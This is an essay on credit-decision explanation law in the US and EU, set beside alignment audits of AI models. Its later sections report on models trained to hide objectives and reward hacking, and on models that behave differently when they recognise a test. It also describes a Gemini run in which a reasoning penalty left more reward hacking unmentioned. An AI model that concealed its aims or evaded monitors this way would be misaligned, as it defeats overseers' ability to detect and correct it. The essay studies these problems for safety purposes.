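If the lender used statistics to set the weights in the invented scorecard, a validator might ask why a year of credit history adds 8 points and an inquiry subtracts 10. The validator would also check whether people who scored 670 repaid more often than people who scored 660, using applicants who were not in the original data. These checks cover far more of the model's behaviour than any single notice does. When a model's theory is hard to evaluate directly, the supervisors' guidance suggests that "interpretability measures"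 may be more practical. Their purpose here is to help understand the whole model, and applicants don't receive the results.

Model validation can miss a false explanation. The Federal Reserve defines model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences, and comparing a model's predictions with later events tests only the predictions. A model could predict repayment very well while its attribution tool named the wrong factor in every denial letter. The bank has to validate the tool separately to catch this.

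The guidance also has limited force. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it states that banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it, although supervisors can still act on unsafe practices. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance with its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). The bulletin also withdrew the OCC's 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models.

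Mortgage lenders face firmer requirements from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy their loans. Both companies introduced rules on AI governance in 2026. According to National Mortgage Professional, Freddie Mac's rules cover performance monitoring, controls for bias and auditable records, while Fannie Mae extends some of its requirements to lenders' vendors. A lender that wants to sell mortgages to these companies has a commercial reason to examine whole models, whatever the banking agencies expect.

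All this work is auditing, which lenders pay for in order to comply. Like bias testing, it looks for known kinds of fault rather than hidden aims. Validators have little reason to suspect hidden aims in a model that only outputs a probability of repayment. The difference between the two kinds of search matters more for language models and AI agents, but the April guidance excludes both because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

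### The supervisors' positions in November 2026

In August, Better Markets (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, called for this exclusion to be reversed. It argued that the exclusion left banks to govern the riskiest and least understood systems by themselves.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners assess such systems. "Super intelligence" is the agency's new term for what it used to call artificial intelligence. The framework covers credit decisions along with payments, fraud detection and customer service.

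Parts of the OCC's supervisory framework come closer to an alignment audit than anything in the rules on adverse action notices, because they concern how a system behaves across situations. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that, before using an AI agent, a bank may document what the agent is and is not designed to do and which actions it could take. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. However, the framework deals with controls on an agent's actions and has no provision for finding out what the agent is trying to achieve. It also sets no enforceable standards.

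The OCC (2026) suggests classifying systems by the consequences of failure rather than their sophistication. A simple agent that can start transactions might be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting. This approach is sensible for payments, but a bank might wrongly put a language model that writes refusal letters in the low-risk group with other drafting tools. The model is a higher risk because a false letter goes to a customer and breaks the law.

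The framework adds little on explanations. Morrison Foerster summarises its position this way: AI does not change a bank's legal obligations, but its complexity and opacity may make an outcome harder to explain. Better Markets objected that this leaves applicants unprotected. Evan LeFlore, the group's director of AI, asked how a bank could call its processes credible if it could not explain a refusal, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). Phillip Basil, another director at the group, said the framework omitted the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for risk. The framework does mention boards and senior managers, but mostly to list things they may do, so his criticism is fair about how little it requires of them, though not quite accurate about what it contains.

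The same month, Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve raised a different problem, which is that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending practices when lenders use them to assess applicants, as PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports. Barr had warned in July 2023 that AI could lead to violations of fair lending rules, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed’s Barr highlights digital redlining risk resulting from AI tools* (2023). A better attribution tool would not solve this, because a notice can correctly give "rental history" as the reason without revealing a pattern across applicants. The CFPB's new version of Regulation B has given lenders less reason to look for such patterns.

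In November, Better Markets called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI, and for independent audits of lending models. American law already comes close to guaranteeing the explanation, at least for consumers. It doesn't generally require independent audits, so the audit proposal would do more to increase demand for research into how whole models behave.

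## The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk decisions

American credit law focuses on the notice to the applicant and leaves most scrutiny of whole models to supervisors' guidance. The EU AI Act puts both kinds of duty into one binding law, with separate provisions for each audience. Annex III lists credit scoring and recruitment as high-risk uses, and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, can be high-risk under Annex I. The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. A bank that buys a scoring model is a deployer, while one that builds its own is both provider and deployer.

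### Who has to be told what

| Provision | Recipient | What they receive | What the company has to know about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50 | People who deal with AI or see AI-made content | A notice or label | Nothing about how it works |
| Article 86 | The person a decision affects | The system's role and the decision's main elements | What decided this case |
| Article 13 | The deployer | Instructions for use | What outputs mean and where the system may fail |
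| Article 14 | Staff who oversee the system | The means to interpret and override outputs | How to tell when an output may be wrong |
| Article 11 | Regulators | Technical documentation | The design and logic of the whole system |

Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) points out that the Article 50 duties apply whether or not a system is high-risk. A chatbot that helps people fill in a loan application has to identify itself as AI even if it does not influence the result. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the Commission has published guidelines on these duties and that a voluntary code covers marking AI-generated content. These measures create work on labels and watermarks but none on explaining models.

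*Article 13* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) goes further, requiring a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". The instructions must give the system's tested accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. The provider must also describe the system's capabilities for explaining its output, but only "where applicable", which seems to exempt a system that has none.

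The instructions must also cover known or foreseeable circumstances in which using the system could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Colorado's law requires developers to disclose only the limitations they know about. Because the EU duty extends to foreseeable circumstances, providers have some reason to look for problems they haven't yet found, which is a step towards an alignment audit. But they can do this just by testing the system on varied cases, and an aim that nobody suspects the system has is hard to call foreseeable.

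A legal expert on Sovrano and colleagues' team worked out what each duty requires of an explanation. An explanation under Article 86 should be short and name the factors that influenced the decision and no others, but it need not give the model's complete rationale. Article 11 documentation must describe the model's overall behaviour completely and in detail before anyone uses the model. Knowledge of a model's internals would help most with this documentation, which regulators read.

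Deployers that use an AI system to assess creditworthiness must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they start using the system, as the commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* explains. None of these duties expressly requires anyone to study the computation inside a trained model.

### The new dates

The EU postponed much of this in July 2026 with the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is separate from the pending package that would amend the GDPR. It took effect on 27 July, three days after publication, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives its number as Regulation 2026/1744. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, leads to these dates:

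| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 50 | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking AI-made content, for generators already on the market by then | 2 December 2026 |
| Articles 11, 13 and 14, for Annex III uses such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles, for AI in Annex I products | 2 August 2028 |
| Compliance for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

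The stated reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Lawmakers did not formally defer Article 86. The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The Commission's consolidated version, AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, shows no amendment, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* still lists 2 August 2026 as the article's start date.

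The right to an explanation under Article 86 will likely be hard to use for now. It covers decisions based on high-risk systems, and the Omnibus deferred the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a company could argue that no system counts as high-risk before December 2027. A rejected job applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the systems listed in Annex III, and that lawmakers could have added Article 86 to the list of deferred provisions if they had wanted to postpone it.

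Article 111(2) gives the company a stronger argument. As amended, it applies the Act to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the deferred date only if the design of those systems later changes significantly. Read literally, this also exempts deployers of every recruitment or credit-scoring system in use today from Article 86, possibly for years. However, the recital explaining the exemption is about providers and burdens such as certification, so a court might decide that the exemption doesn't remove the affected person's right to an explanation. If courts adopt the literal reading, companies will have a reason to keep old models unchanged.

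### Where other EU law comes first

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers all the uses in Annex III except critical infrastructure. It applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it, so organisations do not have to explain the same decision twice under different rules.

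The GDPR already gives a right to an explanation when a decision is essentially automated, so Article 86 matters most when a human has played a real part. For example, a recruiter might use an AI ranking of applicants to decide whom to interview, but read the applications and sometimes depart from the ranking. The GDPR right may not cover the applicants the recruiter rejects, but Article 86 could, because it requires only that the deployer based the decision on the system's output. According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, Article 86 may have limited practical effect because the GDPR already provides a similar right.

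Consumer credit has its own rule, Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), which has applied through national implementing laws since 20 November 2026. When a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of it. According to Górski, the explanation must cover the logic and risks of the processing, and its significance and effects on the decision. The consumer can also give their point of view and ask the lender to review the result.

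Górski concludes that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring at all, because the directive already provides a right to an explanation. That is probably correct for ordinary consumer loans, but a sole trader who borrows for a business isn't a consumer and may still need Article 86 if a loan officer made the final decision.

The directive is easier to invoke than the GDPR. Suppose a loan officer reviews the applicant's score of 642 along with their bank statements and refuses the loan. If the officer did not rely heavily on the score, the lender could deny that this was an automated decision under the GDPR. The lender still owes an explanation under the directive, because the assessment involved automated processing.

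It is less clear what the explanation must contain. Górski lists possible readings ranging from a bare statement that the lender used AI to the complete set of formulas. The wording resembles the GDPR's, so courts will probably borrow from the CJEU's ruling in CK's case and require a true account that ordinary people can follow. But the GDPR has no equivalent of the word "risks". If it means lenders must tell people how the automated assessment could go wrong, they will need to know which applicants their model misjudges and how often.

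### A disputed phone bill in Sofia

The first attempt to use Article 86 in court arose when Yettel Bulgaria, a mobile operator, sued a customer over unpaid charges, including compensation for ending the contract early. An automated system had produced the invoices. In November 2024 the Sofia District Court sent the CJEU 17 questions, which EUR-Lex's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) sets out in full.

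Five of the questions mention Article 86. The Sofia court asks whether a customer has a right to learn which algorithm calculated the invoices and what data went into it, and whether a judge may review an automated decision. It asks whether it can order the company to hand over "the black box data, the source code and the algorithm". It also asks whether a customer can be ordered to pay part of the legal costs if the company explained its algorithm only once the case was in court. Many of the remaining questions are about the size of the termination charge.

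The case was still undecided in late May 2026, according to *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, 2026). Smith wrote that neither this reference nor a second one that raises Article 86 (C-245/25) could succeed under that article, "at least not yet". Article 86 did not apply at the time, and Smith also saw structural problems. One is that calculating phone bills doesn't clearly fall under any use listed in Annex III. The CJEU could still give useful guidance on disclosure, because several of the questions also rely on consumer law and the right to an effective remedy.

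Access to source code would probably settle a dispute about an invoice, since an expert could read the code and redo the calculation. Source code would do much less to explain why a neural network refuses a particular person, because that depends on the numbers the network learned in training. A court that obtained both the code and those numbers would still need an expert with methods for interpreting them. If courts regularly ordered such disclosure, litigation could create demand for interpretability research, though only for explaining the decision in dispute.

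### Scoring explanation methods against the Act

In April 2026 Sovrano and colleagues published a ranking of post-hoc methods by how well they suit each of the Act's duties. They started with 30 survey papers that covered more than 100 methods, focused on the methods that at least ten of the surveys cited, and scored ten methods. They used ChatGPT to produce initial ratings from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as stability, then checked the ratings against the literature and changed all of them.

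They weighted the ratings by what each article requires, giving a mandatory property full weight, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. They excluded methods that explain something other than what the article requires, so a chart of a model's average behaviour isn't scored under Article 86. Each remaining method's overall score is the average of its scores for faithfulness, robustness and, where the article requires it, complexity, which for Article 86 means brevity.

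Under Article 86, stability is mandatory (weight 1) and resistance to manipulation is partly required (weight 0.5). Anchors, a method that searches for conditions that almost guarantee a decision, is rated 1 for stability and 3 for resistance to manipulation. Its robustness score is therefore (1 × 1 + 0.5 × 3) ÷ 1.5 = 1.67 out of 5, or 0.33. The table compares it with SHAP, LIME and DiCE, a program that searches for counterfactual explanations. The figures for LIME and DiCE are calculated from the published ratings.

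| Article 86 | SHAP | Anchors | DiCE | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Robustness | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Brevity | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Overall | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

SHAP also ranked first for Articles 13 and 14, with a score of 0.84, and for the technical documentation, with 0.76. Under Article 86, the order below SHAP means little because two other methods also score 0.67.

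The averaging creates a legal problem. Anchors finishes second despite having the lowest possible rating for stability, which the researchers treat as mandatory, because its short explanations raise its average. A lender could hardly defend an explanation that changes from one run to the next by pointing out that it is short. The scale also starts at 1 out of 5, so a method with none of the required properties would still score 0.20.

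SHAP's perfect faithfulness score assumes that the software calculates exact values, and Sovrano and colleagues note that approximations can be less faithful. The score is also hard to reconcile with Katakam's tests, in which SHAP often assigned importance to irrelevant inputs, even if those tests were somewhat harsh.

Sovrano and colleagues warn that the scores do not prove compliance and are meaningful only relative to the methods they compared. They found that changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 did not alter the ranking, which is reassuring about the weights, but they did not run the same test on the ratings, which are more doubtful. They also have not yet tested whether the scores match outcomes in real deployments or whether applicants understand the results.

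They also considered only methods that treat the model as a black box, so their ranking can't show whether studying a model's internals would satisfy the Act better, or whether a lender would do better with a simple scorecard. They recommend keeping SHAP-based diagnostics in the technical file and showing users simpler rules or decision trees. A company that followed this advice would need a faithful method for the file and a readable one for users, so its compliance budget would fund both.

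### Explanation or justification

Górski argues in an August 2026 paper that technical explanations are the wrong kind to give consumers. A bank that sends a refused borrower a list of model weights has formally complied, but the borrower learns nothing they can act on. Górski calls this a "regulatory fiction". In earlier research, Górski and a colleague showed people with legal training passages in which software had highlighted the text that mattered most to its classification. The participants were used to facts, evidence and argument, and were unsure how to interpret the highlights.

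The argument rests on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they justify it. A judge has to set out the facts, the applicable law and the reasoning that connects them, but doesn't have to describe the brain activity behind the ruling. Nor can the judge just report an expert witness's view. Górski wants the same from a bank that relies on a credit score. The bank's justification should give the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, in an argument that both the consumer and a supervisor can follow. According to Górski, the Berlin data protection authority was the first to require a justification for automated decisions.

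A justification can be legally sound and have little to do with why the model refused. The lender with the invented scorecard could write that it has a duty to lend responsibly, that a short credit history makes repayment harder to predict, and that its policy allows refusal for that reason. All of this may be true, but if somebody else's inquiries in the applicant's file caused the refusal, the letter would draw the applicant's attention away from the one fact that could get the decision reversed.

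Górski's own account supports this objection. Górski accepts that personal bias and intuition affect judges' decisions and that published reasons leave them out. If a model is biased, a refused applicant needs to know about the bias. Sovrano and colleagues, by contrast, count an explanation of a discriminatory model as faithful only if it shows the discrimination.

The comparison with judges is also limited because an appeal court can examine the evidence again and reach its own decision, so a judge's reasons matter even if they omit some of what influenced the ruling. A refused borrower often has only the lender's own review. A lender can also easily rerun a model with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a judge, so it has less excuse for giving reasons that don't match the model's behavior.

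Górski wants to keep technical explanations and add a justification to them. The harder issue is whether the justification has to follow from the explanation. Górski is working on a system in which a language model would write the justification from the data on a case and the output of explanation tools. Because language models can generate false statements, experts would write a set of logical rules to support the model. If the rules blocked any reason that the explanation tools had not identified, the justification would at least be based on the tools' account of the credit model.

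A justification could then show whether the lender was entitled to use a factor. Article 18(3) of the Consumer Credit Directive provides a standard for this by limiting the creditworthiness assessment to relevant and accurate financial and economic information that is necessary and proportionate. An attribution method such as SHAP can show that data about a borrower's friends lowered the borrower's score, but not whether the lender was allowed to use that data.

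*An Uninterpretable Right* (2025) also argues that technical methods can't establish that a decision was legitimate, but adds that they may help people audit systems. If lawmakers treated these as separate tasks, money for letters to consumers would go mainly to legal reasoning and drafting. Demand for interpretability research would then depend on whether the law also required audits.

Górski also reports research in which banks used interpretability mainly to improve their models and help their own developers, rather than to inform customers. This counts somewhat against the claim that compliance makes technical work focus more on users, since banks had their own reasons to understand their models. But these reasons did not necessarily lead to new research, because banks tended to choose simple models that were accurate enough.

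### What BEUC wants from Article 86

BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, campaigned for Article 86 and fears, like Górski, that the article could become a formality. In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC calls for guidelines on what companies have to provide. It also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without being asked and, if they think they owe no explanation, to give their reasons within a short deadline. The Omnibus amended the Commission's duty to publish guidelines on the high-risk rules but did not add Article 86 to that duty.

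BEUC's central proposal is to connect the explanation to the Article 85 right to complain to a market surveillance authority. An explanation should show people whether the company may have broken the Act, for instance by failing to provide effective human oversight. BEUC also thinks an explanation could reveal that a system used biased data or that nobody had validated it properly.

BEUC's reading goes well beyond "the main elements of the decision", and an explanation of one refusal could hardly satisfy it. The deployer would have to disclose facts about the whole system, which it would often need to get from the provider. If regulators accepted this reading, an individual right would create demand for testing whole models, mainly for known faults such as bias.

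A complaint could also bring in an authority that can check the explanation. Market surveillance authorities can obtain documentation and, as Górski notes, source code. Under the Omnibus, bodies that protect fundamental rights can request documents through the market surveillance authorities. But providers of credit and recruitment systems don't have to prepare the technical documentation until December 2027, so an authority that receives a complaint before then may find little to compare the explanation with.

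## Auditing a language model for a hidden objective

A borrower who is refused a loan can ask for an explanation of that decision. An alignment audit may have no specific decision to explain, because the developer wants to know about aims that haven't caused trouble yet. This makes audits hard to evaluate, because if the auditors find nothing, the model may be harmless or they may have missed something. Researchers address this with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a particular aim or habit and to conceal it, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it.

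Much of the later work builds on a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a language model the objective of reward hacking (earning high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring) and trained it to hide that objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

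That is encouraging, but a single game is weak evidence about how audits of other models would go. In another 2025 game, Jordan Taylor and colleagues used models that deliberately underperformed in tests. Black-box access, which means sending a model inputs and reading its outputs, was not enough to identify these models. Games with human teams are also hard to repeat, since they need skilled people who cannot play again once they know the answer. Researchers have therefore started to use AI agents as auditors.

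### Planting a behaviour and hiding it

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, for such agents to investigate. Each plays a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model praises everything Anthropic researchers show it but treats other people normally. Another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and another steers conversations so that users become attached to it.

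The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour, an approach inspired by Marks and colleagues.

At this point many of the models readily confessed when asked. To stop this, the researchers used an automated system to write prompts that drew out confessions, then had another language model rewrite the answers without the revealing parts. They trained half the models to imitate the rewritten answers. They trained the other half on the original confessions as well, as examples of what not to write, and these models hid their behaviours better. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them gave 56 models.

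### How often an automated auditor succeeds

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and finished every attempt with ten guesses about the planted behaviour. An attempt succeeded if any guess was correct.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus changes to internal activity meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
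| Chat, plus summaries of conversations from an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus many varied answer openings for the model to continue | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many varied prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many varied pieces of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. They rely on an extra language model to write varied prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

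One of these tools helped the agent expose the model that flatters Anthropic researchers. When the agent had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies and found the favouritism. This worked in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model, while no tool that reads or changes the model's internal activity helped.

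Tools that use a model's internals did help with some models. One version of PRISM-4 was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts using ordinary chat, and in 8 using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks internal activity into components people can interpret. Some of those components related to AI governance, which prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. But the agent succeeded in 15 attempts with a tool that supplied varied openings for the model's answers.

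Across all the models that had also learned from their own confessions, the agent did slightly worse with the internal tools than with ordinary chat. In the hardest group, which had learned its behaviours from demonstrations as well, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group most resembles future models, so the 58% should not be taken as the typical success rate of a real audit.

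Repeating an audit doesn't reliably fix this, because the agent tends to miss the same things. Using ordinary chat, it recognised a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but recognised a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17. The agent also overlooked evidence it had. When investigating a model that cheats on impossible programming problems, it saw internal components related to programming competitions but kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

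The scoring is also generous, because a developer with ten guesses and no answer key would still have to work out which, if any, was right. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than aims that emerge gradually in ordinary training. But a more capable agent would probably make better use of the tools.

The success of black-box methods matters for the claim about compliance because companies already have some legal reasons to test how their models behave. Article 9 of the EU AI Act will also require providers of high-risk systems to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, and they could use the same kind of prompt-writing tool that an alignment auditor uses. Some compliance spending could therefore improve alignment audits, even though providers would mostly be testing for faults they could already name.

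### Looking for the motive behind the behaviour

Most of the AuditBench targets are behaviours, and the aim behind a behaviour can be harder to find. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes another auditing game, used to test the tool that translates a model's internal activity into English. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation that produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. To win, the auditor had to identify that motivation.

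The auditor won between 12% and 15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even when the auditor had other interpretability tools. In earlier experiments, auditors had won by tracing the odd habits back to the training data that caused them, but this time the auditor had no access to that data. This restriction makes the test more realistic, because the data responsible for a real model's misalignment might be extremely rare or might not exist as a distinct set.

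Even with the tool, the auditor failed at least 85% of the time. That figure isn't directly comparable with AuditBench's 58%, because an auditor in this game could list the chocolate, the tips and every other habit and still lose. But the game is close to what a developer needs from an alignment audit, because someone who knows only the habits can train them away one by one and leave the motivation in place.

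The tool's descriptions can also be false. One description included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as part of a text that did not contain it. Anyone can catch this mistake by reading the text, but a false statement about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes instead of relying on single statements. The tool also takes too much computation to run on every word of a long conversation, since it writes hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words) for each internal state it reads. Anthropic has still used it in audits of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 before their release.

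### Why asking the model is not enough

A model's answers about its own objective are unreliable, although asking would take much less work than other ways of auditing it. The AuditBench models confessed freely at first, but mostly stopped after some extra training, while keeping the behaviour. Confessions can also be false. When the researchers altered internal activity to make models more honest, the models often admitted to misalignment they did not have, and the agent wasted its time on false leads.

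Testing a model's behaviour avoids relying on what it says about itself, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests. Smith and colleagues report that the model had become better at noticing when it was being tested, and that it then chose the most ethical action. When Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed the internal activity associated with this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

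A model may also recognise that it is being tested without saying so. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, Anthropic's translation tool found signs of this awareness 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned it. On a popular set of coding problems, the tool found such signs in 26% of cases. The tool makes mistakes, so some of these readings may be wrong. But it found the same signs in less than 1% of ordinary conversations, so random error is unlikely to explain most of them.

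A model's own report can still be useful when it is about someone else's conduct. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Claude assess each conversation for signs that the user was trying to do harm. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These rates measure agreement with another AI system's judgement, not detection of actual harm. The method has also uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed. A model usually has no reason to protect a stranger who is misusing it, but one with a hidden aim could have a reason to misreport its own conduct.

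### Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is more useful to an auditor than an explanation the model writes afterwards, because the model often uses it to work out the answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argued that developers could search this reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They also warned that some misbehaviour would escape notice and that developers might easily lose this opportunity.

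Google has since given an example of how developers can damage it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut-taking penalty to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

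A rough calculation shows how misleading the text had become. Suppose the model took 1,000 such shortcuts at the start, and that the number grew in line with the signs of hacking:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 888 | 801 |
| Shortcuts the model did not mention | 112 | 459 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,260 |

On these assumptions, the number of shortcuts the model didn't mention quadrupled, while the number it mentioned fell by only about 10%. Someone who counted hacking-related words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. The model probably also used fewer or milder words for the shortcuts it still mentioned.

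In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty changed the text, though the increase in hacking itself may have had another cause. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply to larger runs. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

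Avoiding such penalties may not be enough to keep reasoning informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models can solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control the reasoning they do write. Better initial training and some design changes made models better at solving problems silently. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text written by other models could increase their control over their written reasoning. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect indicators of monitorability, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

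Developers can also fail to notice such abilities. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has stronger control over its reasoning than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the relevant test did not yet exist. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on the institute's pre-release tests of models, that several properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening.

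### Could explanation laws have the same effect?

Explanation laws also pressure lenders to give reasons that look plausible, because a strange or incomplete reason may draw a complaint while a plausible false one may go unnoticed. But a legal duty to send a notice does not itself train a model. The invented scorecard would give the applicant 642 points whatever the letter said, and criticism of the letter would not change the scorecard's weights. In Google's run, by contrast, the same model took the shortcuts and wrote the reasoning, and the penalty changed that model directly.

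The two situations become more alike if a lender trains a language model to write its denial letters and rewards it whenever a reviewer, who sees only the letter, approves one. Suppose an applicant was denied because of three recent inquiries. A reviewer who reads that reason may ask whether all three inquiries belong to the applicant, but would approve a letter that falsely cites short job tenure without asking anything. Training would then favour the false reason. The lender could avoid this by rewarding the model only when its letter matches the factors recorded by the scorecard.

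A language model that also made the credit decision would be an even closer match, because training it to write acceptable letters could change how it decides. Its stated reasons might then become less informative about its decisions, as in Google's run. Lenders could also create the problem without training. If a lender tries ten sets of instructions for its letter-writing model and keeps the one that leads to the fewest complaints, it may be choosing the most convincing letters over the most accurate ones. The effect would probably be weaker, because the lender is choosing among ten alternatives instead of adjusting billions of weights.

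If regulators check only whether a letter is clear and specific, they add to the pressure to produce convincing text. Comparing letters with records of what the model used gives lenders a reason to keep the two consistent. Those records are more useful if nobody rewards or punishes the model for what they contain.

### What Anthropic's tools can and cannot do yet

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey gave the concern about written reasoning as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its priorities. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If more of a model's thinking happens outside the text it writes, developers need tools that examine its internal activity directly.

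According to Lindsey, a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to produce, but translating internal activity into text is proving practical. Tools that do this now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. That fits the results of the auditing game, in which the translation tool helped the auditor considerably but still failed most of the time. Such a tool can give auditors a lead to investigate, but finding nothing with it is poor evidence that a model is safe.

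The team also uses interpretability to investigate incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and organisations and attempts by models to cover up forbidden actions. This work is closer to explaining decisions than most alignment work is, because the team is trying to find out why a model did something it has already done. Lindsey also sees a growing need to explain the causes of misalignment clearly to the public. So some demand for readable explanations now comes from misalignment research, though Lindsey attributes it to incidents, not explanation laws.

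### An audit compared with a credit notice

| | Credit notice | Alignment audit |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The applicant's file and a record of the factors the model used | Repeated use of the model, and often its internal activity or training data |
| What it studies | One decision | Behaviour across many situations and the aims behind it |
| Audience | The applicant | The developer or an outside evaluator |
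| Test of success | The stated reasons match what drove the decision | The auditors find a hidden aim if there is one |

The lender already has the access it needs to write a notice, and a developer has everything it needs to run an audit. But an outside evaluator needs either the developer's cooperation or a legal power to demand access.

In an auditing game, the people who planted the behaviour can check the auditors' answer, but in a real audit nobody knows the answer. Auditors can still test a positive finding. If they suspect that a model favours Anthropic's staff, they can send it the same work twice, changing only the user's stated employer, and compare the replies. This is the same technique as changing one fact in a loan application and rerunning the credit model.

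A negative finding is harder to test, and its value depends on how often the auditors would find a hidden objective if there were one. Suppose a developer thinks its model has a 10% chance of having one, and the auditors never raise a false alarm. If they would find a real one 58% of the time, the rate for the best AuditBench tool, a clean result lowers the chance to about 4.5%. If they would find it only 22.2% of the time, the average for the hardest group of models, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 8%.

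If the auditors report an objective the model doesn't have, the developer may delay a harmless model or retrain it for no reason. If they find a real one, the developer may be tempted to penalise whatever text revealed it, which could teach the model to stop writing such text. If they miss one, the people who use the model may get no sign that anything is wrong, whereas someone refused a loan at least knows about the refusal.

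## The EU AI Act's duties for the largest general-purpose models

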